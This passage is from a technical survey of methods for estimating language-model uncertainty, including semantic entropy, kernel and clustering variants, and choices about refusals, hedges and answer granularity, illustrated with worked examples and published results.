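- **Matching sampled answers.** This method samples 100 answers, groups them by the similarity of their embeddings, and matches each group to a listed answer if one is close enough. It then adds up the probabilities in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1.

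The model was small, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct. Before training, the listed strings had a combined probability close to 0 for almost every question. When sampled, the model gave no listed answer for about 30% of questions. Training on *Family Feud* questions reduced this to 20% on unseen ones.

The real rate of complete misses may be higher, because the threshold for a match was loose. A cosine similarity of 0.35 was enough, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. A miss may mean that the model produced nonsense, or that it gave a sensible answer, such as "maps", that nobody in the panel mentioned, and the list does not distinguish between the two.

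Ignoring unlisted answers also distorts the score. Jo compares two distributions by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a model puts no probability on any listed answer, scoring only the list gives a distance of 0.5, because the sum omits everything the model did produce. Adding an "other" class would raise the distance to the correct value of 1. Jo acknowledges that the probabilities from this method do not form a true distribution, so this distance is not the most suitable measure.

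### Dixon's map from phrases to states

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) presents a method for decisions in which a professional has a short list of possible *states*, such as "urgent" and "routine" for a patient's case. A *semantic map* assigns every possible response to one of these states, or to an extra "unexpressed" state if the response is irrelevant, ambiguous or outside the list.

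In one example, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" both belong to the urgent state. A model may give them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, but 0.20 and 0.40 under another with the same information. The preferred phrase changes, but the urgent state totals 0.60 both times. Under the first prompt, the model also gives 0.25 to "routine follow-up", 0.10 to "insufficient information" and 0.05 to other responses.

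The last 0.05 goes to the unexpressed state. Dividing the other totals by 0.95 gives shares of 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11 for urgent, routine and insufficient information. Dixon still records the 0.05 separately, because this division can magnify errors, especially when the declared states cover little of the model's output. Let m be the smallest total probability that the declared states can have, and let e be the combined error from assigning phrases to the wrong states and miscalculating their probabilities. If e is smaller than m, the errors in the final shares add up to at most 2e/m. With e at 0.03, that limit is 0.075 when m is 0.8, but 0.30 when m is 0.2.

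The rescaled shares still describe the model's choice of words. A further step, fitted to cases with known probabilities, converts them into an estimated probability for each state. For example, a share of 0.60 for urgent phrases might become a probability of 0.51 that the case is urgent.

The researcher must also finalize the map before seeing the test results. They can try several groupings of phrases while designing it, but changing the groupings after seeing the results to reduce errors would bias the measurement toward the result they want.

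Dixon tested the approach on 200 short market commentaries, each labeled risk-on, mixed, risk-off or unsure. Probabilities calculated from the model's phrases picked the reference label 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% when the same model was asked to write out numerical probabilities. This supports using phrase probabilities, but the test did not compare different maps.

Another test changed the prompt without changing the information in it. When the prompt was paraphrased, estimates from two OpenAI models stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% and 100% of cases. When the evidence came before the definitions of the states, the figures fell to 70.8% and 81.3%. The test covered only 24 scenarios, but it shows that grouping synonyms does not remove every effect of the prompt.

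The unexpressed state mattered little in the controlled experiments, where Dixon restricted the responses to three codes that together received more than 99.9999% of the probability. Dixon makes no claim about unrestricted text. Repeating an experiment cannot reveal a mistake in the map. If "monitor closely" belongs under urgent and the map puts it under routine, every run will repeat the error. Independent reviewers or a comparison with alternative maps could reveal it.

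### Exact rules for numbers and dates

For some questions, a program can check whether two answers match without a language model. Till and colleagues limit their method to multiple-choice and mathematical questions for this reason, and say they do so for convenience. They use the same check to group the sampled answers and to mark them against the correct one, so both steps use the same definition of a match.

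Comparing mathematical values is more reliable than comparing text. The answers "0.5" and "1/2" are equal numbers but different strings, so a program that only tidies the text will separate them unless it has a rule for fractions. The mathematics prompt that Nakkiran and colleagues use reduces "x=10" to "10" and writes numbers as digits, which removes many of these differences. Units need similar treatment, since 5 kilometres and 5,000 metres are the same distance.

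Dates are harder because the text may not contain enough information. "01/08/1990" is 8 January in American notation and 1 August in British notation, and a program can only apply the convention its author chose. The answer "1990" has no month or day. Nakkiran and colleagues leave it unchanged and forbid the extractor to invent the missing parts, so it does not automatically match "1990-08-01". Whether it should match depends on how much detail the question requires.

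### Hedges, alternatives and refusals

To find the asserted claim, an extractor has to remove the wording around it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a grouping prompt with an instruction to ignore expressions of uncertainty. Its worked example puts "I guess Paris is the capital of France" in the same class as "Paris is the capital city of France", and puts an answer naming Berlin in a separate class.

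Some words that look like hedges are part of the claim. "Maybe 8 million" expresses doubt about the figure, while "about 8 million" claims only that the true figure is close to 8 million. An extractor that deletes both "maybe" and "about" turns the second answer into a more precise claim than the model made.

Removing real hedges also loses information. Suppose one model answers "Paris" ten times, and another answers "maybe Paris, but I'm not sure" ten times. Each model's answers form one class with an entropy of 0, although a reader would trust the two models to different degrees. Putting hedged answers in a separate class would be worse, since it would split one claim's probability by tone. It is better to record the claim and the degree of confidence separately.

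In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) extracted the assertions in a response and gave each one two scores. The first is how decisively the response states the assertion, and the second is how confident the model is in it, estimated from how often other sampled answers contradict it. A large gap between the scores means the model's tone is misleading. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to more models, tasks and prompts. It found that models generally express their uncertainty poorly, and that prompts inspired by how people reflect on their own thinking can improve this.

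A response can also contain more than one assertion. Splitting "Episode 1 or 2" into "episode 1" and "episode 2" lets a researcher score each assertion separately. In a claim distribution, however, counting the response once for each episode would make the total exceed 1. The researcher can instead give each episode half of the response's weight, or give the combined answer its own class. Halving the weight assumes that both episodes are equally likely under the model, which the response does not show.

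Refusals also need their own class. Suppose a model answers "Paris" twice and "I don't know" eight times. If the researcher discards the refusals, Paris has a share of 1 and the entropy is 0. If the researcher counts them as a class, Paris has a share of 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50. Ten refusals out of ten would still have an entropy of 0, so the researcher must report the share of refusals alongside the entropy, unless they assign such questions high uncertainty by rule, as Farquhar and colleagues did for questions about long passages.

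Lee and colleagues give refusals their own class. Nakkiran and colleagues instead use an extraction prompt that leaves a response unchanged if it does not address the question. "I don't know" and "I can't verify that" therefore remain different strings, and the second-stage judge has to decide whether they match. If it treats them as different, a model that repeatedly refuses in different words will appear to give many different answers.

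### Six responses to one question

The following example puts these steps together. The question is in which episode of an imaginary television series the detective's brother first appears.

| Response | After extraction | Class |
|---|---|---|
| "Episode 1." | 1 | Episode 1 |
| "I think it's the first episode." | 1 | Episode 1 |
| "He first appears in the pilot." | pilot | Episode 1 |
| "Episode 2, when he visits the station." | 2 | Episode 2 |
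| "It was episode 1 or 2." | 1; 2 | Half to each |
| "I don't have reliable information about that." | refusal | No answer |

Extraction removes "I think" and the detail about the station, changes "first" to a digit, and separates the two alternatives. An entity rule then merges "pilot" with "1". Episode 1 has a weight of 3.5 out of 6 (0.58), episode 2 has 1.5 (0.25), and the refusal has 1 (0.17), so the entropy is 0.96. Without grouping, the six different strings would have an entropy of 1.79.

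Several of these decisions could reasonably have gone another way. The table changes one at a time:

| Decision | Largest share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure as described | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Give "1 or 2" its own class | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| Discard the refusal | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Keep "pilot" separate from "1" | 0.42 | 1.31 |

Episode 1 leads every time, so a vote would give the same result. The highest entropy is more than twice the lowest, although the responses are identical. Two studies that handle refusals or alternatives differently can therefore report very different uncertainty for the same model. Whether to group "pilot" with "Episode 1" also depends on the series, since some pilots never air or do not count as the first episode.

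### When the extractor supplies its own answer

A language model that extracts answers can usually also answer the question itself. It needs the question to interpret the response, but seeing the question also lets it replace a vague or wrong answer with its own. Suppose the extractor in the last example would answer that the brother first appears in episode 2, and it writes "2" for the refusal. The share of episode 2 rises from 0.25 to 0.42, and the entropy falls from 0.96 to 0.68. The original model now appears more certain because the extractor added an answer that the original model didn't give.

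This kind of error is unlikely to cancel out over many questions, because a capable extractor will tend to change wrong answers into right ones. That makes the original model look more accurate and more consistent than it is. The extractor may do this more often for well-known facts than for obscure ones, which would distort comparisons between sets of questions.

Researchers try to prevent this through the prompt. Nakkiran and colleagues forbid the extractor to infer missing information or alter a response's meaning, even if the response is incorrect. The grouping prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* rules out judging factual correctness and adding missing answers. However, the extractor may not follow these instructions. A direct test is to give it responses that contain known mistakes and count how many it corrects. Including some refusals would also show how often it invents an answer.

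## Sameness as a matter of degree

Mutual entailment and canonical answers both require a yes-or-no decision about whether two responses match, but many pairs match only partly. In the earlier example about where two countries signed a treaty, suppose the answers are "in Paris", "in France" and "in Japan". A strict rule puts them in three separate classes, which don't record that the first two can both be true.

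Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, object that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". If two models' answers each form three classes, and the class sizes match between the models, both models get the same score, even if one model's answers are closely related and the other's are unrelated.

A strict rule can also put answers in different classes because of a tiny difference in scores. Classifiers and embeddings both give scores to pairs of answers, and a researcher has to choose the cutoff for a match. With a cutoff of 0.5, a pair at 0.51 matches and a pair at 0.49 does not, although the gap may be noise.

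Partial matches can also mislead, because a near miss can still be wrong. In the earlier example about the drug sotorasib, KRAS G12C and G12D are closely related, but only G12C is correct. A model that alternates between them is guessing at the very detail being tested, and counting the two answers as half the same would understate its uncertainty. Whether degrees of similarity help therefore has to be tested empirically.

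### An entropy for partial matches

The calculation starts with a table of similarities. Take two identical answers and a third with a similarity of 0.5 to each:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Dividing every entry by 3 makes the diagonal add up to 1. The sum of the diagonal is the *trace* of a matrix. The next step is to find the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how much of it lies along each of several independent directions. They always add up to the trace, so if none is negative, they can take the place of probabilities in the entropy formula. The result is the *von Neumann entropy*, which comes from quantum physics:

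H = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

Here the eigenvalues λ are 0.79, 0.21 and 0, and the entropy is 0.52. Putting the third answer in its own class would give 0.64, and merging all three would give 0. The next table varies the third answer's similarity to the other two:

| Similarity | Von Neumann entropy | Entropy with a cutoff at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0 |
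| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods agree when every similarity is 0 or 1 and the classes are fully separate. The matrix then consists of blocks, one for each class, with zeros everywhere else. Each block has a single eigenvalue above zero, equal to the class's share. In the first row, these eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3. Nikitin and colleagues prove that, for any set of classes, the result is ordinary semantic entropy if every entry in a class's block is p/m, where m is the number of answers in the class and p is its probability.

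### Kernel Language Entropy

Raw similarities don't always work in this formula. In the earlier example about when a band broke up, A matched B and B matched C, but A did not match C. With 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, one eigenvalue of that table is −0.41, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Kernel Language Entropy avoids this by converting the similarities into a *kernel*, a matrix with no negative eigenvalues:

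1. Sample ten answers.
2. Run the entailment classifier on every pair in both directions. Entailment scores 1, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0, and the two scores add up to a weight between 0 and 2.
3. Treat the answers as points in a graph and the weights W as the strengths of the links between them.
4. Compute the graph Laplacian L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix containing the total weight of each answer's links.
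5. Compute the heat kernel K = e^(−tL). If heat starts at one answer and spreads along the links for a time t, K gives the amount that reaches each of the others.
6. Rescale K so that its diagonal entries are equal and its trace is 1, then compute the von Neumann entropy.

"In Paris" and "in France" would get a weight of 1.5, because the first entails the second and the reverse is neutral.

The treatment of neutral pairs can change the score considerably. The table shows the entropy of ten answers when every pair has the same label in both directions, using the default t of 0.3:

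| Label for every pair | Semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| Contradiction | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Complete agreement scores 0.15 because the heat has not finished spreading at t = 0.3. The heat kernel's scores are so on a different scale from those of semantic entropy, although both can rank questions by uncertainty. If t is too large, even weakly linked answers merge and the entropy falls towards 0. Nikitin and colleagues chose t either with labelled questions or by checking how quickly the entropy fell as they added links to artificial graphs. Both methods worked about equally well.

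They tested 12 models on the five datasets that Farquhar and colleagues had used, and asked for answers in full sentences. These are the AUROC scores for the two largest models:

| Dataset | Llama 2 70B Chat: semantic entropy | Llama 2 70B Chat: heat kernel | Falcon 40B Instruct: semantic entropy | Falcon 40B Instruct: heat kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
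| SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| SVAMP | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The average gain was 0.09 for Llama and 0.04 for Falcon. Across all the models, the gain was clear for those trained to follow instructions and only marginal for the others. On Llama, P(True) averaged 0.77, close behind the heat kernel's 0.79.

Some of the gain may come from compensating for the classifier's mistakes. In one example from Natural Questions, the model's answer was correct, but the classifier marked only two of the sampled answers as equivalent, so semantic entropy was high. The heat kernel treated the other pairs as partly similar and gave a lower uncertainty estimate. A more accurate yes-or-no classifier might also have lowered the estimate by merging the answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from real degrees of similarity.

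### Nearest neighbours and longer answers

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that strict classes become less useful as answers get longer. On five question-answering datasets, answers averaged 4.1 words for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.9 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama2-7B. Longer answers formed more classes, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD. If all ten answers fall into separate classes, discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 whether the answers are near-paraphrases or unrelated. Counting classes also ignores how closely the answers within each class agree.

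Their estimator doesn't form classes. For n answers, with f as the similarity between two of them, it is

U = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

For each answer, the inner sum combines its similarities to all the answers, including itself. The outer sum averages the results, and the minus sign ensures that greater similarity gives a lower uncertainty score. A smaller τ gives an answer's closest neighbours more influence. With τ = 1, the three-answer example scores −1.90, compared with −2.10 if all three are identical and −1.76 if the third is unrelated to the other two. These negative scores are useful only for ranking. The formula reduces to discrete semantic entropy if every pair within a class gets the same suitable constant and pairs from different classes contribute nothing.

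Across the five datasets, the average AUROC was 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 0.79 and 0.80 using discrete semantic entropy. The gain for four other models was only 0.01 or 0.02, and it was smallest for Llama2-7B, which fits the argument about length.

The difference was larger for summaries. Nguyen and colleagues measured how well each score identified poor outputs for rejection, where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. On two summarization datasets, the estimator scored 0.26 and discrete semantic entropy scored 0.14 when the researchers judged quality by word overlap with a reference. When they judged it by comparing embeddings, the scores were 0.64 and 0.37. The gains on two translation datasets were smaller, from 0.57 to 0.63 and from 0.70 to 0.75.

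These tests measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on the words that two texts share in the same order. It gives "the capital is Paris" and "the capital is Madrid" a similarity of 0.75, although they contradict each other. The question-answering test also used word overlap to decide which answers were correct, so the estimator and the marking scheme could make the same mistakes. This cannot explain the whole improvement on summaries, because measuring similarity by entailment still gave 0.22 and 0.57.

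It is also unclear how much the nearest neighbours contribute. AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 0.830 and 0.832 as τ varied from 0.1 to 100. At τ = 100, the formula ranks questions almost exactly by average similarity. But a separate baseline that averages word overlap scored only 0.79, and the formulas do not explain the gap.

Kernel Language Entropy did worse here than in its original tests. With the heat kernel, it scored 0.78 and 0.77 on the two newer models, slightly below discrete semantic entropy. This is possibly because the models were prompted for the briefest possible answer instead of a full sentence, which left fewer partial matches for the kernel to use. The two studies also marked answers differently, so we can't tell from their results which method is better.

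### A score without a named claim

Both methods measure how much the answers disagree, but neither identifies the answer the model gives most often. "Paris, Paris, Rome" and "Rome, Rome, Paris" get the same score because their similarities differ only in the order of the rows. Semantic entropy also gives both sets the same score, but it sorts the answers into classes, so a researcher can still report that Paris has a share of 0.67 in the first set.

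The eigenvalues don't give the probability of each answer. In the three-answer example, the largest eigenvalue was 0.79, but its eigenvector combines all three answers, with weights of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.21. If the answers are "Paris", "Paris" and "France", 0.79 is not the probability of either "Paris" or "France". A researcher could choose the answer with the greatest total similarity to the others as a representative, but this doesn't give that answer's probability.

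In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) similarly object that Kernel Language Entropy doesn't show which groups exist or which response represents each one. This matters little if the only purpose is to flag unreliable answers, but a vote or a claim distribution requires knowing which claim has the probability.

One compromise is to form classes first and then apply the kernel to them. In tests by Nikitin and colleagues, this variant also outperformed semantic entropy, though by less than the version that compares individual answers. The classes' shares still show which claims the model is more likely to make, and the kernel lowers the uncertainty score when the classes are closely related.

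### Clusters and thresholds

Clustering embeddings turns degrees of similarity into classes. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) starts with each response in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two responses is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and the distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs with one response from each. Merging stops when the smallest distance between clusters exceeds 0.35, so clusters merge only if their average similarity is at least 0.65.

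The threshold has a large effect on how well the score detects wrong answers:

| Maximum distance | AUROC | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.72 | Separates paraphrases |
| 0.20 | 0.78 | Separates minor differences in wording |
| 0.35 | 0.83 | Usually groups equivalent answers |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | Merges close but distinct answers |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | Merges contradictory answers |

No threshold can correct an embedding that places contradictory answers close together, which *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* found to be common.

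Raveendran and colleagues choose the number of clusters separately for each question. They attach the question to each response before embedding it, then try different numbers of clusters, favouring compact clusters that are far apart. They also reject any grouping in which a cluster's members are, on average, too far from its *medoid*, the response at its centre. Because the medoid is an actual response, such as "in Paris", it gives the cluster a readable name. Adding up the probabilities of the responses in each cluster gives a distribution over named answers.

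Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, this method had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 80% and than Kernel Language Entropy in 90%, counting ties as half. But the margins were small. For Falcon-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B, its AUROC minus that of semantic entropy ranged from −0.010 to +0.017 across the five datasets. The researchers also tuned two settings on labelled answers for each combination, while semantic entropy needs no such tuning. The limit on distance from the medoid averaged 0.11 for Falcon and 0.23 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, so a limit that suits one model may not suit another.

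The search for the number of clusters also starts at two unless all the embeddings are practically identical. Nine answers of "Paris" and one of "It's Paris" would therefore normally form two clusters, even though they make the same claim.

### Soft membership

*Soft membership* divides a response among several clusters. Karimi and colleagues take the cosine similarity between each response and each cluster's centre, then add 1 and divide by 2 to get a score from 0 to 1. They rescale each response's scores to add up to 1. A cluster's share is its average membership over all the responses, and the uncertainty score is the entropy of these shares divided by the maximum possible entropy.

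The method therefore produces a number for each cluster, which a similarity matrix does not, but that number can be far from the share of responses in the cluster. Suppose nine responses are "Sydney", one is "Canberra", and their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Each "Sydney" response scores 1 for its own cluster and 0.75 for the other, so the method counts it as 57% Sydney and 43% Canberra. The overall shares are 0.56 and 0.44, although the model answered "Sydney" nine times out of ten.

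Karimi and colleagues give shares of 0.87 and 0.13 in their version of this example. Their formula produces those numbers only if the two embeddings point in almost opposite directions, which is unlikely for two Australian cities offered as answers to the same question.

Soft membership doesn't remove the jump in the uncertainty score at the threshold either. If the tenth response has a similarity of 0.66 to nine identical ones, all ten form one cluster and the score is 0. At 0.64, the tenth response becomes a second cluster and the score rises above 0.99 out of 1. Counting the responses in each cluster would give 0.47.

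The full method also raises the score when the clusters look unreliable, for example because the largest one is small or its members are far apart. This adjustment accounts for most of the improvement over semantic entropy, as these AUROC scores for Mistral-7B show:

| Method | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Soft clusters | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
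| Soft clusters with adjustment | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

These figures also depend on embeddings for marking, because a response counts as correct if its embedding is close enough to that of the reference answer. An embedding that places a wrong answer near the right one can therefore distort both the clusters and the marking.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) avoids the cutoff by combining embeddings and entailment scores in a graph, then dividing each response among a fixed number of communities whose weights add up to 1. Because this number is fixed in advance, even ten identical answers are spread across several communities. The entropy can still be low because those communities have similar embeddings, but their weights are not the probabilities of different claims.

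Soft membership would be more useful if it measured doubt about which claim a response makes. If a judge gives a 70% chance that "the early seventies" means the same as "1971" in reply to a particular question, the response could count 0.7 toward that class and 0.3 toward another. Averaging these weights over the responses would then give the expected share of each claim. There is no such doubt about "Canberra", so none of its weight should go to "Sydney", however similar their embeddings are.

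## How much detail makes two answers different

Some answers are hard to group even when their meaning is clear. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which Llama 2 70B Chat is asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1998, and others gave 1 October 1998. The algorithm put these in separate classes and flagged a likely confabulation, although the reference answer was simply 1998. String entropy correctly gave no warning.

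The entailment judge was correct here. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but the reverse is false, so the mutual entailment rule puts them in separate classes. Farquhar and colleagues say that separating them would be right in some contexts, but that the exact day probably didn't matter in this one. A better judge would not have helped, because the rule separates answers whenever one contains a detail the other lacks, even if the person asking doesn't need it.

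### One set of answers, three entropies

Suppose ten answers to the BSkyB question consist of four of "1998", three of "1 October 1998", two of "October 1998" and one of "1999". The entropy depends on which details count:

| Details that count | Classes and shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Day, month and year | 1998 (0.4); 1 October 1998 (0.3); October 1998 (0.2); 1999 (0.1) | 1.28 |
| Month and year | October 1998 (0.5); 1998 (0.4); 1999 (0.1) | 0.94 |
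| Year only | 1998 (0.9); 1999 (0.1) | 0.33 |

Someone writing a history of British television may need only the year, while someone looking for newspapers from the day of the launch needs the full date. The choice also changes the result of a vote, which is "October 1998" in the second row and "1998" in the other two.

Even for a reader who needs the full date, 1.28 is a poor measure of doubt about the day, because most of the entropy comes from differences in how much detail the answers include. The three answers that give a day all agree on it. If they had given 1, 5 and 20 October instead, the entropy in the first row would rise to 1.61, and the last row would stay at 0.33. The entropy among those three answers alone would rise from 0 to 1.10. It is therefore more informative to report how many answers give a day and, separately, how far those answers agree.

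A missing detail may still be a sign of doubt. *Granuscore* (2026), which presents a measure of how specific a sentence is, describes speakers as choosing a level of detail that balances reliability against what their audience expects. Bouchard and colleagues found that a claim's absence from a model's other long responses was useful evidence against the claim. The same could be true of a missing day, but the ten answers above aren't enough to tell.

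Across six models and four question sets, *Granuscore* also found that questions, reference answers and model outputs consistently differ in how detailed they are. Mismatches like the one over BSkyB are therefore unlikely to be isolated.

### Prompts that draw the line in different places

Researchers who use a language model to compare answers have to tell it how to treat extra detail, and their instructions conflict. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to add phrases such as "it is likely" to their answers. To check that this had not changed the answers themselves, they pooled 20 responses from before training with 20 from after and had a language model group them. One example in the grouping prompt treats "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" as different answers when the question is where Barack Obama was born. Another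 treats "professional basketball player" and "basketball player" as the same answer when the question is what LeBron James's profession is.

These examples differ because of their questions, although each pair has one general answer and one more specific one. The first question asks about a profession, and a basketball player by profession is a professional basketball player, so the two answers entail each other. The question about Obama doesn't specify the city, so "Hawaii" doesn't entail "Honolulu".

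*Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur, 2024) uses a more lenient prompt to mark answers against a reference. Under this prompt, two answers count as equivalent even if one contains more information, as long as they give the same answer to the question. The prompt doesn't define when two answers to a question are the same, so judges could reasonably disagree about whether to accept "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which are both true, though "Honolulu" contains more information.

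Each prompt suits its purpose. If training had made a model say "Hawaii" where it used to say "Honolulu", Eikema and colleagues would want to detect the change. A correct extra detail is usually harmless when a grader is marking an answer right or wrong.

A rule made for marking answers can group together answers that make different claims. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* mentions a possible rule that treats two answers as equivalent if a language model gives them identical scores. If the only scores are right and wrong, ten different wrong dates would form a single class with an entropy of 0, although the model that gave them is plainly guessing.

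A lenient rule can also make the marking arbitrary. In *Calibrated?*, the grouping prompt ignores differences in detail, and the marking prompt accepts "third-generation cephalosporin" when the reference answer is ceftriaxone, an antibiotic of that type. The researchers marked one randomly chosen response from each class and applied the result to the whole class. Suppose a class contained "ceftriaxone", "a third-generation cephalosporin" and "cefotaxime", another drug of the same type. The general answer could match either drug, but the two drugs are different answers. All three responses would count as correct if the judge happened to mark "ceftriaxone", but all three might count as wrong if it marked "cefotaxime".

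### When one answer can replace another

Marking is naturally one-sided. A student who adds a relevant detail to the model answer deserves full credit, but one who leaves out an important detail may not. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, therefore define a relation with a direction. Given the question and the passage it is about, one answer can replace another if it meets two conditions:

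1. It contains at least as much relevant information as the other answer.
2. It adds nothing misleading and no excessive, superfluous information.

One of their questions asks why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species. The reference answer is "location", and a model answered "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions". The model's answer can replace the reference, but replacing it with the reference would lose the explanation. Another question asks what is typical of the weather in Southern California besides many sunny days. The reference is "infrequent rain", and the model answered "rain", which is wrong without "infrequent". A common score based on shared words gives this wrong answer 0.67 and the good answer about Warsaw only 0.14.

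Bulian and colleagues had people apply the definition to several systems' answers, each paired with a reference answer it did not exactly match. The raters accepted 55% of the pairs, and two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time.

Their examples also show that the question and passage can determine whether two answers match. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" only because the question asks which types of teachers are retiring. Another question asks who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world. "Queen Bees" matches "women" here only because the passage uses "Queen Bees" as a metaphor for women. A judge that saw the question but not the passage would probably treat the two answers as different.

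The definition works well for marking, but it cannot sort sampled answers into classes, because it is not symmetric and the samples include no reference answer. If an algorithm used the first member of each class as the reference, the classes would again depend on the order of the answers. A class that began with "1998" could also include both "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998", which contradict each other.

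Requiring that each answer can replace the other restores the symmetry. This test is close to mutual entailment, except that it ignores irrelevant details. If the day of BSkyB's launch is irrelevant, "1998" and "1 October 1998" can replace each other and belong in one class. The test improves on strict entailment for such questions, but someone still has to decide which details are relevant.

### Two names for one thing

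Two answers can also refer to the same thing in different terms, with neither being more detailed. The German logician Gottlob Frege gave an example in his 1892 essay *On Sense and Reference*: "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus. It is trivial that the morning star is the morning star, but astronomers had to discover that the morning star is the evening star. If a name contributed only the object it refers to, both statements would carry the same information.

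Frege concluded that a name also has a *sense*, the way it presents its object. Someone can believe that the morning star is a planet and doubt that the evening star is one if they don't know that both names refer to Venus. On a rival view, the two beliefs have the same content, and only the person's way of grasping that content differs. Both views have to allow that a person can accept one sentence and reject the other.

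Grouping by entity and grouping by meaning can give different results, and the question determines which is right. In Greek myth, Oedipus marries Jocasta without knowing that she is his mother. If the question is whom Oedipus married, "Jocasta" and "his mother" are the same answer, so grouping by entity is correct. A judge that compared only the meanings of the words would count them as two answers and overstate the model's uncertainty.

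If the question is whom Oedipus believed he was marrying, "Jocasta" is right and "his mother" is wrong, even though both refer to the same person. Grouping by entity would merge the two answers, so five responses of each kind would give an entropy of 0 instead of 0.69. The entity rule that Lee and colleagues use is therefore safe for most questions about people and places, but not for questions about what someone believed, wanted or feared.

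A similar problem arises if the judge has information that the answering model lacks. A model might have learned many facts about "Jocasta" without being able to connect them to "the mother of Oedipus". Merging the two answers is correct for measuring accuracy, but it could make the model's knowledge look more unified than it is. A simple check would be to ask the answering model whether both phrases refer to the same person.

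### Questions with several correct answers

So far, answers in different classes have been incompatible, but some questions have more than one correct answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions about headaches, each with 18 correct responses out of 20. For the active ingredient in Tylenol, all 18 are acetaminophen. For an over-the-counter headache drug, six are acetaminophen and 12 are ibuprofen.

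The share of responses that answer acetaminophen falls from 0.9 to 0.3, although it is a correct answer to both questions. If the two wrong responses to each question match each other, the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.90. The groupings are accurate, since acetaminophen and ibuprofen are different drugs, but the higher entropy does not indicate a higher risk of error.

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built a set of 12,000 questions called MACE. It covers six subjects, including awards, political offices and rivers, and has equal numbers of questions with one, two, four and six correct answers. Questions on the same subject follow the same templates. For example, one template asks for a person who received a given award between two years, and a wider range of years allows more correct answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, averaged over the subjects:

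| Correct answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Confidence from agreement among responses | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8% | 57.9% | 49.7% | 45.2% |

When a question has one correct answer, agreement among responses is only 3 percentage points above accuracy, but when it has six, agreement is 26 points below. Each additional correct answer makes it easier to be right but gives the responses another way to differ, so accuracy rises and agreement falls.

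The effect was stronger in the larger of two Llama models. Between one and six correct answers, agreement fell by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to larger models knowing more of the correct answers. As support, they report that larger models had more answer classes with a probability above 0.1. This count includes wrong answers, so it is indirect evidence of knowledge.

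The problem also makes uncertainty scores worse at identifying wrong answers when a test mixes the four types of question. Between questions with one correct answer and the full mixture, AUROC fell from 0.789 to 0.725 for semantic entropy and from 0.802 to 0.753 for agreement among responses.

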